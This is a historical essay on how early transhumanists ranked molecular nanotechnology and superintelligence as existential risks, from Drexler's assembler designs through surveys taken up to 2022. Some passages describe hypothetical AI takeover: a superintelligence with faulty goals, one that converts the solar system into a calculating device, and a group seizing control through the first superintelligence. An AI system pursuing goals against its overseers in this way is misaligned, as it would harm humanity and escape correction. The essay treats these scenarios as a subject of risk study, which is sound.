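# Why molecular nanotechnology faded while AI rose among early transhumanist risk priorities

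## Nanotechnology, superintelligence and the people who feared both

Molecular nanotechnology is the American engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects with molecular machines that grip reactive molecules and place them exactly where they should bond. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small group of people, many of them in California and most in touch by email, counted both as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most were transhumanists or close to transhumanism, a movement that advocates using technology to extend human lifespans and abilities. By the mid-2010s, their successors had nearly dropped nanotechnology from their priorities, while concern about AI went on to reach governments.

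That change could show good judgement, ordinary updating on evidence or plain luck. Telling which depends partly on what these people feared in the first place. It also requires separating whether a technology arrives, whether it behaves dangerously and whether it causes the catastrophe people feared. People now remember the nanotechnology worry only as "grey goo", a scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the biosphere. Drexler coined the phrase, but by 1991 he was already more concerned about deliberate abuse than about any such accident.

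### What Drexler proposed

The fear of nanotechnology concerned only Drexler's proposal, which has little to do with most of what goes by that name. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). That includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and the microscopes that image single atoms. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) set all of these aside, because none of them lets anyone program the manufacture of a large object. Its reviewer also knew of no argument that ordinary nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe.

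In ordinary chemical synthesis, molecules drift through a solution and react when they happen to collide in the right way. In mechanosynthesis, Drexler's machines would hold a molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, controlling where and in what order reactions happen. Freitas and Merkle (2004) add in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of replicator designs, that the mechanical force can supply the energy for a reaction that would not otherwise occur.

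Building things atom by atom requires tools far smaller than human hands. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) proposed developing these tools in stages, starting with protein engineering because living cells already use proteins as molecular machines. Designed proteins would build a second generation of machines from other materials. These machines, which Drexler called assemblers, could bond atoms into a far wider range of stable patterns and build more machines like themselves.

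In the 1986 design, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce at length, a box of about a million atoms supports a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, which could be a polymer with bumps that trigger arm motions and tool changes. Conveyors bring in molecules, some as fuel and some as building material. Drexler argued from size alone that the arm would be fast. An arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can swing back and forth about fifty million times as often, so a million movements a second would be slow. Drexler wrote in his book that assembler-built products would not include everything that could exist, and the term "universal assembler" occurs there only once, in a section heading.

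In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew partly out of his doctoral thesis, Drexler described a factory built from this machinery. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and a mechanism sorts and orients them. Mills, which repeat a single operation, join the molecules into small parts, and programmable arms join those into bigger ones. Freitas and Merkle describe ten stages of progressively larger machines that produce an object of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres after roughly an hour. This scheme was later called atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he considered his analysis of it less uncertain than the one in *Engines of Creation*, though chemists and physicists have disputed the feasibility of both proposals.

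The two designs raise different fears. An assembler is small, mobile and self-contained, like a bacterium. The arms in a factory are fixed in place and depend on a supply of prepared molecules, so they cannot escape. But Drexler still expected factories to make more factories. The capabilities he listed in *Nanosystems* include a production system that can double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours.

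### Copying in a thousand seconds

Drexler estimated that the parts of a complete self-replicating assembler (several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer) would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the assembler would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

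If a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds and each copy does the same, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, so one machine would become 2 to the power 36, or about 69 billion. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

If the atoms are mostly carbon, those 69 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. After about eight more hours of copying, the total would reach a ton. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but added that the bottle of chemicals would have run out long before then.

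The arithmetic shows how fast replicators can multiply while their food lasts, but not whether they can find food. Bacteria double about as quickly and have not buried the planet. To become grey goo, a replicator would have to leave its bottle and take both materials and energy from soil, leaves and animals. Such a machine would be much harder to design than the one in the example. The factory version of the calculation is slower but in some ways more troubling, because it doesn't require a replicator to escape. If the number of factories doubles every 10,000 seconds, one factory becomes about 400 in a day, provided its owners can supply the feedstock and power.

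### Accident, malice and an arms race

Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit distinguished between the dangers of nanotechnology in their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. Its chapter on risk is online as the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*. They asked first whether fallible people of goodwill could use the technology safely, and their answer was a clear yes. When they asked whether anyone could keep the peace, their answer was "an apprehensive maybe".

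They argued that a runaway accident was unlikely because engineers would have no reason to build a replicator capable of one. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would cost more than one that runs on petrol and would break down more often, so nobody makes one. Ralph Merkle, then a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made the same point about bacteria. They synthesise all twenty amino acids because they live in a hostile world, but in a factory with a steady supply of parts that ability would waste time and energy. The three authors therefore proposed a design rule against making any replicator that can run on an abundant natural compound. Building an omnivorous replicator anyway, and trusting a built-in clock to stop it, would be like wiring a house with dynamite and relying on the safety catch.

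This is a good argument about accidents, but it doesn't cover a person who wants the explosion. The authors wrote that if anyone were free to build anything, someone would eventually assemble a dangerous replicator and turn it loose, "if only out of sheer spite". They proposed regulation under which the public would get approved products from special-purpose machines that could not copy themselves, and experimental devices would first have to pass inspection. More than two decades later, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that runaway replicators remained possible in principle. Phoenix thought it likely that someone would try to make them one day, but both men expected other dangers to be more probable and to come sooner.

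They feared cheap weapons. With molecular manufacturing, a state could go from a working prototype to mass production in days, and the 1991 authors called the prospect of an arms race "terrifying". Because the factories could keep doubling in number, a state that started slightly earlier might soon be far ahead, and a rival who foresaw this would have a motive to strike first. Phoenix suggested that one country might use force to keep another from getting the technology. Open Philanthropy guessed that the worst products might be new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Someone who rejected grey goo entirely could still hold this fear, because it requires only working factories, not machines that can live in the wild.

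Outsiders nevertheless tended to start with grey goo. A contributor to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering*, a 2004 collection of workshop papers, put it at the top of the ethical questions about molecular manufacturing, alongside the collapse of the world economy under unlimited production.

### The intelligence explosion

The argument about AI is older than *Engines of Creation*. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces its first clear statement to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever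 need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument also depends on a premise Good did not spell out, that each round of improvement makes the next possible at a decent pace. If the returns diminish quickly, the explosion stops. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later framed this as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further intelligence a gain in intelligence will produce.

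In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Transhumanists never agreed on this. As late as 2005 Bostrom reported that some thought a sudden break likely, while others expected no dramatic change from progress in AI. He also mentioned uploading, in which technicians would scan a brain finely enough to reconstruct its network of neurons and run it on a computer.

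None of these concerns was based on machines that anyone had seen working. The organisers who introduced Drexler's 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence* recalled that AI was rudimentary when people first discussed advanced AI, so they had to extrapolate from ideas about human thinking. Concerns about nanotechnology were at least based on a design with specified parts and a cycle time.

### The circles and who moved between them

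Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out. They wanted to prepare the world for nanotechnology and help introduce it safely. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlements. Freitas and Merkle record that members kept discussing the regulation of replicators through the 1990s. In February 1999 the institute brought Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and others together in Monterey, California, for a weekend meeting that led to the first version of its safety guidelines.

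The extropians were a looser group. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The name plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and stands for its opposite. Bostrom judged that the institute's mailing list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas, mattered most. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and most extropians wanted the technologies whose dangers they discussed.

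The transhumanist community was also small. In a message to the list headed *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) named the organised groups he knew of and asked whether he had missed any. There were four: one in Sweden, one in the Netherlands, some Bostonians who went by "Bostropians", and the Extropy Institute. In the same message he described extropianism as transhumanism with something like anarcho-capitalism added. Max More objected, and a day later Bostrom apologised and called his own lines confused. Early in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable.

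Several people belonged to more than one of these circles:

- Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and chaired Drexler's doctoral committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bostrom also names him among those who gave reasons to think human-level AI could come by 2050.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued for the same possibility, took the prospects of molecular nanotechnology seriously, and published a ranking of existential risks in 2002.
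- Eliezer Yudkowsky posted to the extropian list as a teenager, made forecasts about both technologies in 1999, and became one of the best-known voices on the danger of AI.
- Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the list, wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Drexler was one of his heroes and that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong.

Drexler himself moved from nanotechnology to AI. The Foresight Institute lists him as a co-founder who is no longer associated with it, and by 2018 he was lecturing on how superintelligence might emerge.

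The Foresight members and extropians who agreed that both technologies were dangerous were to a large extent the same people, and they had read the same few books. Their agreement in the later record should therefore not count as two communities reaching the same conclusion separately.

### What the two worries had in common

Both worries started from what physics allows, with living things as evidence that something similar can exist. Cells show that molecular machines can build molecular machines, and brains show that matter can think. Neither fact shows when engineers could do the same, or that their planned approach would work. The difficulty of building either technology, and the time it would take, were very hard to determine in advance. Bostrom wrote that this was true of nanotechnology even if it was physically possible.

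Both arguments relied mainly on feedback. In the foreword to *Unbounding the Future*, Stewart Brand, the editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, expected breakthroughs in nanotechnology to be "self-accelerating and self-proliferating", much as advances in computing had been. But an assembler makes more assemblers of the same quality until the feedstock runs out, whereas Good's machine makes a better machine, and nobody in the 1990s could say where that improvement would stop.

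Forecasts for the two technologies also depended partly on each other, because each technology would help people develop the other. Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes computers that would perform 10^16 instructions per second per watt, which would have helped anyone trying to build an artificial mind. A superintelligence could presumably solve the design problems that held nanotechnology up.

Another factor was the belief that somebody would build these technologies regardless. The Foresight Institute chapter treats any affordable technology with large commercial, medical and military uses as almost sure to appear, and nanotechnology as seemingly inevitable. People who believe that will focus on preparing. The chapter also predicts that abuse of nanotechnology would become visible long before it was devastating. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought developments were very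 unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless a government did the work in secret. Good's argument, however, implied that a machine that improves itself might leave its makers very little time after the first warning sign.

Bostrom's remaining premise was that even someone who gave these technologies a small chance of arriving soon should take them seriously, because their effects would be so extreme. People who reason this way will prioritize some dangers that never arrive, and they can do so without having made a mistake.

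## How the two dangers were ranked, 1986 to 2026

From the publication of *Engines of Creation* in 1986 until 2000, the evidence about how people ranked the two dangers is mostly indirect. Drexler and Peterson built the Foresight Institute around nanotechnology, which shows that they focused on it but not how they would have ranked its dangers against those of AI. Explicit comparisons start in 2000. The later ones come from surveys, books and open letters that differ in the questions they cover and the people whose views they record. They all indicate that AI rose above nanotechnology as a priority, but they are much less useful for dating the change.

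### Joy's essay and Bostrom's list

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not a transhumanist. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering because the products of all three could copy themselves. He wrote that a bomb goes off once, but one bot can become many. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information.

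Joy didn't rank the three, but his dates put nanotechnology ahead of intelligent machines. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020, and that intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He had arrived at the date for assemblers only recently. After he spoke at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, conversations with physicists convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy went back to *Engines of Creation* and decided that the dangers were greater than Drexler had thought.

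A working molecular switch is weak evidence that anyone can build an assembler. Joy linked the two partly because he expected molecular electronics to be very lucrative and to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology.

The essay's account of AI also differs from Good's intelligence explosion. Joy took much of this account from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to compete with humans for matter, energy and space, and to displace them much as mammals from North America had displaced South American marsupials. This seemed near to Joy because he expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

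Bostrom's ranking followed a year later, and he addressed it to people already worried about the dangers. In *Existential Risks*, a message to the extropian list dated 12 May, Bostrom (2001) offered readers a paper he had just presented at a Foresight gathering. He also sent the institute a notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, in which he wondered whether the paper could become a Foresight white paper and said it gave "particular attention" to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

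In the version that a journal published the next year, *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted the dangers by the way they would end things. "Bangs" are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that leave no intelligent life descended from Earth. Bostrom tried to put these roughly in order of probability, and the first six were:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live
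4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo

Below these he put something unforeseen, physics disasters, natural disease, an asteroid or comet, and runaway global warming.

Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top largely because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against one. He also thought the technology would be hard to control, since it would require no rare isotopes or large, conspicuous factories. He put accidental misuse five places lower because, like Drexler, he thought careful engineering could largely prevent it. He gave superintelligence a single paragraph, with the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

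Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not as a firm claim, so it is easy to read too much into first place and fourth place. AI also appears in a second category, "shrieks", in which some posthuman future arrives but is a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. One shriek is a superintelligence with faulty goals. Another is an uploaded mind that makes itself superintelligent and shuts everyone else out. A third is a repressive world government, which a small group might establish by controlling the first superintelligence.

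Bostrom thought the shrieks had substantial probability, but he never ranked them against the bangs. Even on his views in 2002, the total probability of AI ruining the future by any route might have been higher than the total for nanotechnology. He listed which technology would come first among the questions still to be answered. The audience may have mattered too, since he first presented the paper to people who had come to hear about nanotechnology.

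### The Oxford conference of 2008

The nearest thing to a vote came in July 2008, when Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks. On the last morning, Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and then Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke about molecular manufacturing. Ronald Bailey, who covered the meeting for *Reason* in *The End of Humanity*, wrote that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism had acknowledged that neither was an existential risk. He then introduced AI and nanotechnology as two dangers that were.

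Participants also received a questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the medians, of which these are the most relevant:

| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
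| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Respondents gave AI and nanotechnology weapons the same 5% chance of causing human extinction, just above the figure for all wars combined. They ranked nanotechnology above AI only for smaller disasters, judging it two and a half times as likely to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%.

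The two technologies also differ in how quickly the estimates fall as the death toll rises. For nanotechnology weapons, the extinction figure is a fifth of the figure for a million deaths, but for AI it is half. These ratios of medians aren't true conditional probabilities, but they suggest that respondents thought of nanotechnology as a weapon that could kill on any scale, and of superintelligence as something that probably wouldn't kill anyone but might well kill everyone if it did. The extinction figure for nanotechnology accidents is a tenth of the figure for weapons. By 2008 this group had largely set aside grey goo but still kept nanotechnology at the top of its list.

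Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they left out blank answers even though some respondents may have meant them as zero, in which case the true medians were lower. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophic risks, whose programme featured both technologies prominently. The 5% figures are therefore not good evidence of what scientists in general, or even people who study disasters, believed.

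Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the institute, had doubts about the exercise. In a blog post a few days after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), he wrote that just having people estimate likelihoods was to "invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Summarizing the talks and discussion, he listed bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning disasters nobody had yet thought of, as the top existential concerns. He considered all of these unlikely for the moment but expected the risks to grow. He thought that in a few decades bioweapons and nanoweapons might account for much more of the total risk.

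### What Foresight called itself

The Foresight Institute's names and mottos give a second, rough indication. It became the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005, and by the time it went back to its old name in 2009, its stated focus was "Advancing Beneficial Nanotechnology". Its new president, J. Storrs Hall, was by then broadening the focus to include AI, which he discussed in *Prometheus*, a reply to Phoenix on the institute's site. He also restored an early motto, "Preparing for future technologies". Hall wrote that "nanotechnology" had meant something radical when the institute began, but that the word had since become much inflated. He wanted the institute to attend to radical technologies, whatever people called them.

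By 2026 the institute listed AI for science and safety first among its fields. Nanotechnology came second, followed by biotechnology and longevity, neurotechnology, and space.

These changes reflect interest more than fear. Hall wrote that by far the greatest danger he saw in nanotechnology was that people wouldn't develop it soon enough. He argued that if early humans had set up panels to study fire, they would have understood the burns much better than the benefits. Phoenix had hoped the institute would say more about the dangers of molecular manufacturing, and had promised that if it didn't, his own centre would do its best to provide balance.

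The changes do show that AI had become part of the institute's official business by 2009, and that its members could take up AI without giving up nanotechnology. The institute still runs conferences on molecular nanotechnology and gives annual prizes for work in the field, so enthusiasm for the technology continued after people stopped regularly listing it among the main threats to humanity.

### Later lists

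By 2012, readers of LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, were giving a different answer from the Oxford group. In that year's readers' survey, 160 people (13.5%) chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, and 49 (4.1%) chose nanotechnology. Engineered pandemics came first with 23%, and environmental collapse second with 14.5%. Each person could pick only one disaster, so the results don't show how many still had nanotechnology in second or third place.

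Longer lists of risks kept nanotechnology for a while. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong compiled the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which lists nanotechnology and AI among the "emerging" risks, together with synthetic biology and unknown consequences. They searched the academic literature, looked at what leading organisations were working on, and then discussed the selection at two workshops, one of them with risk experts at the Future of Humanity Institute. The participants added the collapse of the global system and removed nothing. Nanotechnology's inclusion doesn't mean they gave it the same weight as AI, because a risk had only to be potentially extreme and something people could act on. In the same year Open Philanthropy still thought nanotechnology worth a separate review.

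Three years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* had one chapter on the risk from AI and another on how to govern it. The report gave nanotechnology no chapter and mentioned it briefly in the introduction, as something that "might seem far-removed", and in the explanation of the categories, where it was still an emerging risk. Synthetic biology also lost its separate entry, but the report covered it in the discussion of biological weapons and pandemics. The foundation had a different team and a shorter list of risks in 2018, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is the closest thing to a before and after from a single organisation.

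In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chances that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, a one in ten chance and engineered pandemics one in thirty. He gave nanotechnology no separate figure but included it in "other anthropogenic risks", a category for the remaining human-made dangers, which he put at one in fifty altogether. His estimate for nanotechnology must therefore have been below 2%, and probably well below.

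Ord's total for all risks was about one in six. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that this is close to the 19% from 2008. Ord's total was one person's estimate and included permanent ruin as well as extinction, while the 2008 figure came from a conference. But if the two totals are comparable at all, these thinkers' overall estimate of the danger did not fall much over those twelve years. The estimate for AI doubled from 5% to 10%, while the estimate for nanotechnology weapons fell from 5% to part of a combined 2%.

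The next large exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, left nanotechnology out of its main questions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes questions about global risks from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI, along with dozens of shorter-run questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

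The median probability given to extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, both below the 5% that the Oxford participants had given fourteen years earlier. The participants were different from those in the Oxford survey, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Still, AI had come to dominate the discussion even though not every group of forecasters thought it more dangerous than the 2008 group had. It rose in the rankings partly because molecular nanotechnology, the other main danger, dropped out of them.

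In May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes in full. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In 2000 Joy had explained the danger of intelligent machines alongside those of nanotechnology and genetic engineering. The 2023 statement used comparisons that any government would recognise. This was sensible whatever its drafters thought of nanotechnology, so the omission is weak evidence about their private estimates. It is better evidence that people no longer needed to mention nanotechnology when presenting AI as a serious danger.

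ÓhÉigeartaigh gives AI its own section but atomically precise manufacturing only one sentence, in a section that also covers physics experiments and unknown future technologies. That sentence cites a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler. But he thinks technologies not yet developed will probably pose catastrophic risks and may plausibly be the greatest direct threat of human extinction. So on his view, nanotechnology lost its separate place while the general category it belonged to stayed near the top.

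People who still estimate the risk from nanotechnology don't always rank it last. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives personal estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which its author calls "poorly-thought-out". They include 50% for AI, 0.5% for nanotechnology, 0.3% for nuclear war and 0.1% for climate change.

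### Dating the crossover

AI overtook nanotechnology some years before nanotechnology largely disappeared from discussion. In 2008 the two ranked equal as extinction risks, and nanotechnology ranked higher as a cause of smaller disasters. By 2012 LessWrong readers were choosing AI more than three times as often as nanotechnology. AI therefore probably moved ahead between 2008 and 2012, at least among people close to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, though for some of them it could easily have been earlier. Yudkowsky's readers were always likely to favour AI, and might have given the same answer in 2008 if asked.

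The disappearance came later, mostly between 2015 and 2020. Nanotechnology was one of twelve named risks in 2015, received only passing mentions in 2018, and was part of Ord's category of remaining risks in 2020. It was not among the headline topics of the 2022 tournament, a major study of existential risk. It is fair to say that the worry faded in the mid-2010s, if that means the middle of a slow decline rather than a point at which people stopped believing in the danger.

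Nobody appears to have asked the same people the 2008 questions again, so comparisons can't separate changes of opinion from changes in who was asked. The outcome being estimated also changes, from deaths to extinction to existential catastrophe, and the time frame changes from by 2100 to "the next hundred years".

The sources are also not independent, so much of the apparent shift in the field may reflect a few colleagues in Oxford changing their minds. Bostrom wrote the 2002 list and helped run the 2008 survey, and his institute hosted one of the workshops for the 2015 report. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the institute. Sandberg and Ord spoke at the 2008 conference, and Sandberg contributed to the 2018 report.

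## The view that nanotechnology faded because it could not be built

Nanotechnology may have dropped off the lists because nobody came close to building it. In *Why won't nanotech kill us all?*, Bouchard (2023) asked the Effective Altruism Forum why people had stopped fearing it, and the answers were mostly about engineering. One commenter wrote that research had stalled in about 2010, and another that progress had been much slower than frightened people had expected.

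Some critics have argued that the machines Drexler described are chemically impossible, and others only that they are so hard to build that nobody needs to plan for them yet. A person could reasonably stop worrying for either reason. But impossibility is much harder to show than difficulty, and most of the evidence since 2001 concerns difficulty.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could never work. In a chemical reaction, the neighbours of the two bonding atoms move too, perhaps five to fifteen atoms in all, and Smalley thought an assembler would need manipulators to control every one. Because manipulators are also made of atoms, that many could not fit into a space about a nanometre across,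 which he called the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom bonded to a manipulator firmly enough to be carried will often not come off in the right place. He considered both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied later that year. They answered the fat-fingers argument by pointing out that many reactions have only two reactants. One can be fixed to a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. The neighbouring atoms need no fingers of their own because their bonds already limit where they can move. This answers the objection as Smalley stated it. In an open letter in 2003, Drexler complained that nobody had proposed "Smalley fingers", and Smalley agreed that such fingers could not work.

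Smalley's misreading was partly excusable, though, because *Engines of Creation* had described machines that bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, a few at a time. Open Philanthropy noted that Drexler has since called the idea of building "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularisation. In the proposal that survives the fat-fingers argument, tools carry small reactive molecules and perform a limited set of reactions.

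The reply to the sticky fingers objection was weaker. Drexler's group accepted that some reactions would have this problem but denied that all would. That is logically correct, but an engineer needs at least one tool that releases what it holds at the right moment, and for the carbon structures Drexler had in mind, the candidate tools existed only in calculations.

The group also brought up the ribosome, the molecular machine in every cell that joins amino acids into proteins in a specified order. It has neither problem, so neither can be fundamental. This refutes Smalley's strongest claim, but a ribosome is a different kind of machine from the one Drexler proposed. It is floppy, works in water and makes only proteins. In his last exchange with Drexler, in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley asked how a nanobot would obtain enzymes and repair them. He added that biology,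 for all its variety, cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes or solvents, and that simpler machines working in solution would help to build them. His answer meant that the ribosome was no longer an example of the proposed machine, though it could still be a distant ancestor.

In his final letter, Smalley made a better argument than the one about fingers. He wrote that a machine pushing two molecules together along a few directions will usually make the wrong product, and that very few reactions will suit the method. Drexler had claimed that mechanical control would prevent most side reactions and make each step about as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. Testing this requires bringing the molecules together many times and counting the products, and in 2003 nobody had done so for anything like Drexler's designs.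 None of the people Open Philanthropy later interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

### Heat, surfaces and the route from soft to hard

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, was a more patient critic than Smalley. In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, he argued that cells work because they exploit the physical conditions at the nanometre scale, whereas Drexler's stiff gears and arms would have to overcome them.

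Heat is one of those conditions. It makes every part of a machine jitter, with an average squared displacement of k_BT/s, where T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and s is the stiffness of whatever holds the part in place. At room temperature, k_BT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre will move by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small compared with the 0.15-nanometre length of a carbon–carbon bond. An arm a hundred times softer will move by about 0.2 nanometres and may well hit the wrong atom.

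Drexler had dealt with thermal motion in *Nanosystems*, and it is a large part of why he wanted stiff, diamond-like materials. Thermal motion therefore doesn't prove that a stiff machine must fail, though Drexler accepts that it prevents a soft machine from doing the same job. He told Open Philanthropy that a device made of biological molecules might build things to a precision of about a nanometre, but would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately.

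Surfaces cause another problem. Very small parts have so much surface for their volume that attractions too weak to matter in ordinary machinery can make them stick together. Bare surfaces of stiff materials are worse, because their outermost atoms have unused bonds and will react with almost anything, including one another. Drexler proposed capping those bonds and keeping the machinery in a vacuum. That is reasonable for a sealed device, but a factory must constantly take in raw material, and a single stray molecule could spoil a tool.

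Even if a stiff factory would run once it existed, someone has to build the first one. Drexler's preferred route begins with soft machines made of protein or DNA, which would then make harder ones. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would make that transition, although he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds. His objection is a good reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show that a stiff factory is impossible.

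### What the official reviewers found

Official reviewers spent only a few pages on whether molecular nanotechnology could be built. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the idea, saying they knew of no peer-reviewed work suggesting that Drexler's machines were possible and had found no mainstream scientists or companies interested in developing them. Open Philanthropy found that the discussion took up two pages. It cited the correspondence between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. It also seemed to be about the small mobile assemblers proposed in 1986, leaving the later factory design largely unexamined.

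Congress asked the US National Academies to review the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the resulting report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), has four pages on whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing could work. The committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations, but it had trouble judging them because hardly anyone had demonstrated the underlying ideas in a laboratory. Drexler was also asking what might eventually be possible, a question that neither ordinary science nor ordinary engineering tries to answer. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would achieve, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that might connect the theory to practice, but the federal programme funded other kinds of nanotechnology.

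The danger depended on those unknown quantities. Drexler's factories could double their capital in 10,000 seconds because he expected each device to perform a million operations a second. If the real figure were a thousand times lower and everything else stayed the same, doubling would take about four months, and other governments would have time to notice. So someone could accept every physical principle in *Nanosystems* and still doubt that a small lead would turn into military dominance within days.

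The physicists and engineers who talked to Open Philanthropy in 2014 and 2015 mostly took this middle position. In *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014*, Marblestone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he thought molecular manufacturing was compatible with the known laws of physics, but that many of Drexler's specific ideas might turn out to be wrong. He said researchers in 2003 still lacked the basic tools and knowledge to pursue it. He thought the technology was extremely unlikely to lead to grey goo or international instability within ten years.

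### Ten months with diamond

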